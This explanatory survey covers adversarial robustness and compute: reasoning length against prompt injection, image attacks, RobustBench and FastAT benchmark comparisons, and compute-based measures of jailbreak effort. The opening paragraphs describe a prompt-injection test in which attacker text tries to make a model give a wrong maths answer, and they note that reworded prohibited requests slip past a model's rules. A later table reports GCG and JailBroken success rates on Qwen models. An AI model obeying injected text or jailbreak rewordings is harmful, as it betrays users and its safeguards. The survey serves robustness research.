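Some language models, called reasoning models, can also use more computation by writing out more intermediate steps before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the amount of reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. In one experiment, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero, without any adversarial training. More reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

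More reasoning helped most clearly when the rule was unambiguous. When the attacker asked for help with something prohibited, another language model could often reword the request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning didn't prevent this. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack meant to make the model reason less, the reverse of a slowdown attack.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only when the intermediate steps were hidden from the attacker. When the attacker could read those steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A likely reason is that a longer text has more places where prohibited content can appear, even if the final answer is harmless.

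Reasoning is less effective against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that maximum reasoning in Zaremba and colleagues' image test lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. They propose that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so adversarial training should make the extra computation more useful.

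To test this, they attacked three models that answer questions about pictures, using PGD to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. They added an instruction to resist misleading content and repeated it up to five times, which gave the models more text to process. The table shows the average number of PGD steps a successful attack needed at the very large ε of 64/255.

| Adversarial training | No instruction | Given once | Given five times |
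|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The model with extensive adversarial training clearly gained the most, but mostly from receiving the instruction once. Repeating it four more times raised the average by about 12 steps, and the averages for one and five copies each have a standard error of eight to ten steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence that robust models can follow a protective instruction under attack than that additional computation protects them.

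McDonald and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step about 200 images altered to fool other models. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% without adversarial training and from 62.0% to 73.0% with extensive adversarial training. But the extensively trained model scored almost the same on the unaltered images, 62.0% without reasoning and 72.5% with it. Since the attack had no visible effect on this model, reasoning improved its ordinary recognition rather than its resistance to attack.

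McDonald and colleagues ran a more direct test with a larger reasoning model, InternVL 3.5. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens per image did little to improve its accuracy on the altered images before the part of the model that processes images was adversarially fine-tuned. After that, the longer reasoning helped significantly, but it required computation in addition to that used for adversarial training.

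## How should defences with different goals be compared?

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks only by robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, so a defence with another goal usually ranks low. Of the 98 defences on the list, HYDRA, which prunes networks, is 48th. Wong and colleagues' fast version of FGSM training is 82nd, and MMA, which tries to increase the average margin, is 84th. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who introduced the leaderboard in *RobustBench*, gave the same three lines of work as examples of defences with "additional goals" and warned that these goals strongly affect the final score. Some entries have a footnote such as "Compressed model", but the leaderboard has no column for parameters, FLOPs or training time.

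### What RobustBench fixes and what it leaves free

RobustBench fixes the test images, the attacker's limits and the main attack. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves, at ε = 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. If any other attack gives a lower score, the network is ranked by that score. AutoAttack also warns of possible gradient masking when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. One defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4% had 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack.

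Networks can't enter if their gradients are zero for most inputs, if they make random choices, or if they run an optimisation for every input. Croce and colleagues exclude them because these designs often defeat standard attacks without making a network much more robust. The rules therefore keep out randomised smoothing and most adaptive test-time defences, whatever their merits.

Entrants are free to choose the architecture, the training budget and the training data. These four entries show how much that matters:

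| Rank | Network | Additional training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |
| 13 | WRN-70-16 | External images | 65.87% |
| 37 | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 58.50% |
| 47 | WRN-70-16 | None | 57.14% |

The two WRN-70-16 networks come from the same paper, and the one trained with external images is 8.7 points more robust. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) listed them as the best networks with and without external data. The PreActResNet-18 outranks the WRN-70-16 trained without external images, despite having less than a twentieth of the parameters, so the ranking is a poor guide to which architecture or training method is better.

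The leaderboard's column for extra data doesn't count synthetic images, presumably because the generators were trained on CIFAR-10's own training set. The top entry is therefore listed as using no extra data, although a footnote mentions its 300 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues needed more than 10²¹ FLOPs to train this network.

Ignoring training time can also hide a method's main advantage. Free adversarial training ranks four places below Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, with the same architecture and 2.6 points less robust accuracy, but in its developers' comparison it took a seventh of the time.

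### Does synthetic data inflate the scores?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that large synthetic datasets give networks an unfair advantage on the test. They found that synthetic images resembled the test images more closely than the original training images, and that networks gained most on the test images with the closest synthetic matches. Training on the most similar 1% of the synthetic images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. They conclude that networks in effect train on near-duplicates of the test images, so the leaderboard may overstate the networks' robustness on new images.

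The findings could also reflect a real gain in robustness. A generator trained only on the training images has no direct information about the test images. If it learns well what such images look like, some of its output will resemble the test set, and some will resemble any new set of similar images just as closely. The 1% experiment doesn't settle whether the gain is real, because picking the images most similar to the test set uses information that the full synthetic dataset doesn't contain.

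Earlier evidence shows that more realistic synthetic images improve robustness even when the selection doesn't use the test set. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) divided six million synthetic images into ten groups by how easily another network could tell them from real ones. A ResNet-18 trained on the most realistic group was up to four points more robust than one trained on the least realistic.

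A better test would measure robust accuracy on newly collected images. Croce and colleagues measured it on several variants of CIFAR-10, including a new test set, and found that networks with higher robust accuracy on the original test set also tended to do better on the variants. But they did this before networks trained on 50 million or more synthetic images dominated the leaderboard.

No direct reply to Pan and colleagues seems to have appeared. Researchers still train on synthetic data, as Huang and colleagues did in 2026.

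### The FastAT Benchmark

Chao Pan and Xin Yao, two of the researchers behind that argument, published *FastAT Benchmark* in April 2026. *FastAT Benchmark* holds constant nearly everything that RobustBench lets vary. Pan and Yao reimplemented over twenty training methods in a single codebase, most of them alternatives to PGD training that need less computation. They ran each method with three random seeds for 100 epochs, using the same optimiser and batch size. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, without external or synthetic images.

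Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from Tiny ImageNet to choose the best version of each network. They then measured that version's robust accuracy, as well as the training time and peak memory. The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 for nine of the 21 methods, with the standard deviation between seeds for the AutoAttack results.

| Method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory |
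|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 GB |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 1.90 GB |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | 80.61% | 55.77% | 49.44 ± 0.14% | 2,552 | 1.40 GB |
| GAT | 85.10% | 53.81% | 49.15 ± 0.15% | 2,876 | 1.90 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 1.95 GB |
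| PGD training | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 1.30 GB |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 2,121 | 1.40 GB |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 | 2.50 GB |

None of the following three defences is best on every measure. PGD training with averaged weights was the most robust. FGSM-RS-CS, which combines FGSM from a random start with steps to make training converge more smoothly, took about a quarter of the time but was 1.85 points less robust. GAT, which uses guided adversarial examples to smooth the loss, took 41% as long as the PGD training and its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher, but it was 1.3 points less robust.

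The choice of attack also changes the ranking of defences. LIET scores 1.8 points higher than PGD training with averaged weights under PGD-50, but half a point lower under AutoAttack. SSAT, another single-step method, drops by 13 points from PGD-50 to AutoAttack, compared with about four for PGD training with averaged weights.

Weight averaging makes a larger difference than most choices of training method. It raised PGD training's robust accuracy from 44.33% to 50.49% and added only about 1% to the training time, though it lowered clean accuracy by three percentage points. Pan and Yao state that they averaged the weights for every method so that none had an advantage. However, PGD training has two rows, and the plain one evidently lacks averaging. Pan's later work describes averaging as part of the benchmark's protocol, so the fast methods probably do use it.

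The row with averaging is therefore the fair baseline for the fast methods. LIET scores 5.7 points higher on robustness than PGD training without averaging, but slightly lower than PGD training with it. The paper's conclusion that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training holds mainly for the baseline without averaging. LIET did beat PGD training with averaging on Tiny ImageNet, by 19.88% to 19.77%, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

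Averaging every method's weights may still favour methods prone to catastrophic overfitting, because averaged weights can stay robust for a while after the current weights collapse. Weight averaging and keeping the best version of each network probably explain why plain FGSM training has 37.28% robust accuracy in the benchmark instead of almost none.

Equal numbers of epochs also don't mean equal computation. PGD training could run for about 26 epochs in the time that FGSM-RS-CS takes for 100. Someone with a fixed computing budget needs to know which method would produce the more robust network in that time, but the benchmark doesn't show this.

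Results on CIFAR-10 don't always carry over to harder datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images, was the most robust fast method on CIFAR-10 but the least robust of all 21 methods on CIFAR-100, with 14.41%. A method can also need too much memory to be usable. FGSM-PGI, which stores a perturbation for every image, needed 18.57 gigabytes on Tiny ImageNet, while LIET needed 4.61.

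### The case for an open leaderboard

Researchers can't use a controlled benchmark to find improvements in anything it holds fixed. If every researcher had used a ResNet-18 and the original 50,000 images, nobody would have found out how much synthetic data or a better arrangement of layers can improve robustness. Someone who wants to download the most robust network available also has little reason to care whether its robustness comes from its data or its training method.

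Making networks public also helps expose weak defences. Croce and colleagues collected more than 80 of the networks in a public library, so anyone can attack them. One entry from 2021, a wide ResNet with an unusual additional block, had 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy fell to 64.20% when testers also used adversarial examples made on the network its developers had built it from.

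Earlier projects either had no standard attack or did not continue. RobustML, a website for checking published claims, relied entirely on volunteers to attack the defences, and too few did. Competitions in 2017 and 2018 compared defences once and then ended. Many researchers tested new attacks on the same two well-known networks, although on one of them the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. A large public collection of networks makes it harder to mistake an attack that suits one network for a generally stronger one.

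### Pareto-optimal methods and weighted scores

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A method is Pareto-optimal if no alternative dominates it. Five of the 21 methods are Pareto-optimal for training time and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10: FGSM-RS-CS, FGSM-UAP, LIET, NuAT and PGD training with averaged weights. GAT isn't Pareto-optimal, because LIET is faster and more robust.

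The set of Pareto-optimal methods depends on which measures the comparison includes. Adding clean accuracy raises the number of such methods from five to ten. GAT is one of the additions, because its clean accuracy is 4.4 points higher than LIET's. Adding peak memory raises the number to 12. With enough measures, almost every method is best at something, so a comparison should include only the measures that matter for its purpose.

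A weighted score appears to avoid this problem by producing one winner, but the weights decide which method wins. Suppose the score is

$$\text{score}=\text{robust accuracy}-c\times\text{training hours},$$

where c is the number of percentage points that an hour of training must gain to be worthwhile. The table applies three values of c to three of the CIFAR-10 methods.

| Method | c = 1 | c = 1.5 | c = 2 |
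|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, averaged weights | **48.54** | 47.56 | 46.59 |
| GAT | 48.35 | **47.95** | 47.55 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.13 | 47.88 | **47.63** |

Each method ranks first once, although the measurements are the same. A phone maker that trains one network for millions of devices might use a c close to zero, while a student sharing one graphics card might use a high one. If only the final score were published, neither could see which value of c had been chosen.

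This kind of score can also miss Pareto-optimal methods. FGSM-UAP is slightly faster than LIET but over half a point less robust, and no value of c makes it the best of the five. It would still be the right choice for someone whose time limit allowed FGSM-UAP but not LIET.

For similar reasons, Bunzel reports the loss of clean accuracy separately from robust accuracy. The size of this loss depends on the baseline. On ImageNet, robust networks were on average 8.52 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks with a matching architecture, but 17.88 points less accurate than the best ordinary network of any kind. The first figure estimates the accuracy lost to robust training, and the second also includes the accuracy lost by not using the best architecture and data.

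### How many runs are enough?

Three runs give a reasonable average for a stable method but are too few to estimate reliably how often an unstable one fails. ELLE's CIFAR-10 result, for example, is what two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce. Neither the average nor the standard deviation describes what a user would get, so a paper should report the individual results and the number of collapsed runs.

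Even if no run fails, the true failure rate may be high. After n successful runs, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The bound is 63% for three runs and 26% for ten. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 successful runs. Few researchers have the compute for that many runs of PGD training, but some could do them with a fast method on small images.

The usual checks can also miss failures. In one of Pan's runs, PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images stayed high although the network had lost its robustness on the test images. A table can also hide failures by omitting the method that failed. The Tiny ImageNet table in *FastAT Benchmark* leaves out N-AAER, a single-step method. Pan's later table of the benchmark's released results gives N-AAER's average on Tiny ImageNet as 8.74%, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points.

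Small differences in speed should be treated with the same caution. FGSM with a random start took 1,902 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 2,066 on CIFAR-100, a difference of 9%, although the two datasets have the same number and size of images and the networks are almost identical. FGSM-RS-CS was only 2% faster than the next method on CIFAR-10, so it may not be the fastest. It was faster than PGD training by far more than such variation could explain.

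### The attacker's budget

A defence can look better simply because the attacker has less computation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations on nine image classifiers and gave each attack the same limit on forward and backward passes. They took the lowest robust accuracy that any attack achieved at each ε, then scored each attack by how closely it matched the resulting curve over the whole range, with 100% for an exact match.

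The same attack can score very differently in different implementations. AutoAttack's version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A paper should therefore name the implementation and settings as well as the attack.

For language models, *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026) proposes measuring the attacker's effort in FLOPs. Suppose one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another on the tenth. Both have a 100% attack success rate after ten attempts, but the second takes about ten times as much computation to break if every attempt uses the same amount.

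Suppose an attacker runs N trials of at most λ steps each. Let S(λ) be the number of trials that succeed, and let Fᵢ(λ) be the FLOPs that trial i uses until it succeeds or reaches the limit. The framework calculates

$$R(\lambda)=\frac{S(\lambda)}{N},\qquad C(\lambda)=\frac{F_1(\lambda)+\dots+F_N(\lambda)}{N}.$$

R is the share of trials that succeed, and C is the average computation per trial, including failed trials. Plotting R against C as λ grows gives a risk-compute curve. One summary of the curve is the amount of computation at which half of the trials have succeeded. The next table gives this amount in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate after ten steps. GCG uses gradients, whereas JailBroken wraps the request in ready-made templates.

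| Model | GCG, compute | JailBroken, compute | GCG, success | JailBroken, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Not reached | 21.2 | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, more safety training | 189.0 | 24.5 | 67% | 83% |

More safety training made the Qwen3 model much easier to break with GCG but slightly harder to break with JailBroken. JailBroken takes less compute, and an attacker who can choose will use it on either model, so the improvement against JailBroken probably matters more than the loss against GCG.

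FLOPs aren't a perfect measure of effort. Breaking the largest Qwen2.5 model with GCG took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest, mostly because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and so needs far more arithmetic per step, rather than because it needed more steps. FLOPs also leave out the human work of inventing JailBroken's templates. An attacker may also save computation by preparing an attack on one model and using it on another, although only 15% of such attempts succeeded in the paper's test.

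### What to hold fixed for each goal

Defences can be compared by their robustness when they use the same computing resources, or by the resources they need to reach the same robustness. Either comparison must use the same dataset and the same limits on the attacker for every network, and test each network with an attack suited to its design. The table lists what else each goal requires.

| Goal | Hold fixed | Report |
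|---|---|---|
| Highest robust accuracy | Test images, ε and attack | Architecture, all real and synthetic training data, training FLOPs |
| A better training method | Architecture, data and training compute | Clean and robust accuracy for every seed, tuning runs |
| A small network | Training data, and either storage or latency on the target device | Accuracy at several sizes, FLOPs, extra training, and a small dense network as a baseline |
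| Cheap training | Architecture, data, and either training compute or target accuracy | Hours and hardware, FLOPs, peak memory, tuning runs, collapsed runs |
| Protection that varies with the input | Architecture, data, training compute and the range of ε tested | Clean accuracy, robust accuracy at several ε, average margin |
| Computation that varies with the input | Hardware and average FLOPs on clean images | Accuracy under attacks on all exits, average and maximum FLOPs, FLOPs under a slowdown attack |
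| Making attacks expensive | The attacker's knowledge, the available attacks and the test for success | Success rate against compute for each attack, including transferred ones |

A small network may also need a different training budget from a large one, as the scaling law for CIFAR-10 implies. Training both for the same number of epochs could make the small one look worse than it could be. Comparing them at several budgets avoids this but requires more training runs.

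Comparisons of training time can easily leave out tuning. Pan's method uses a penalty similar to NuAT's, and the penalty strength that worked on CIFAR-10 gave only 11.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Reducing the strength from 4 to 1.25 and adjusting a second penalty raised this to 27.15%. Finding the new values took several more training runs, which the reported time for a single run doesn't include.
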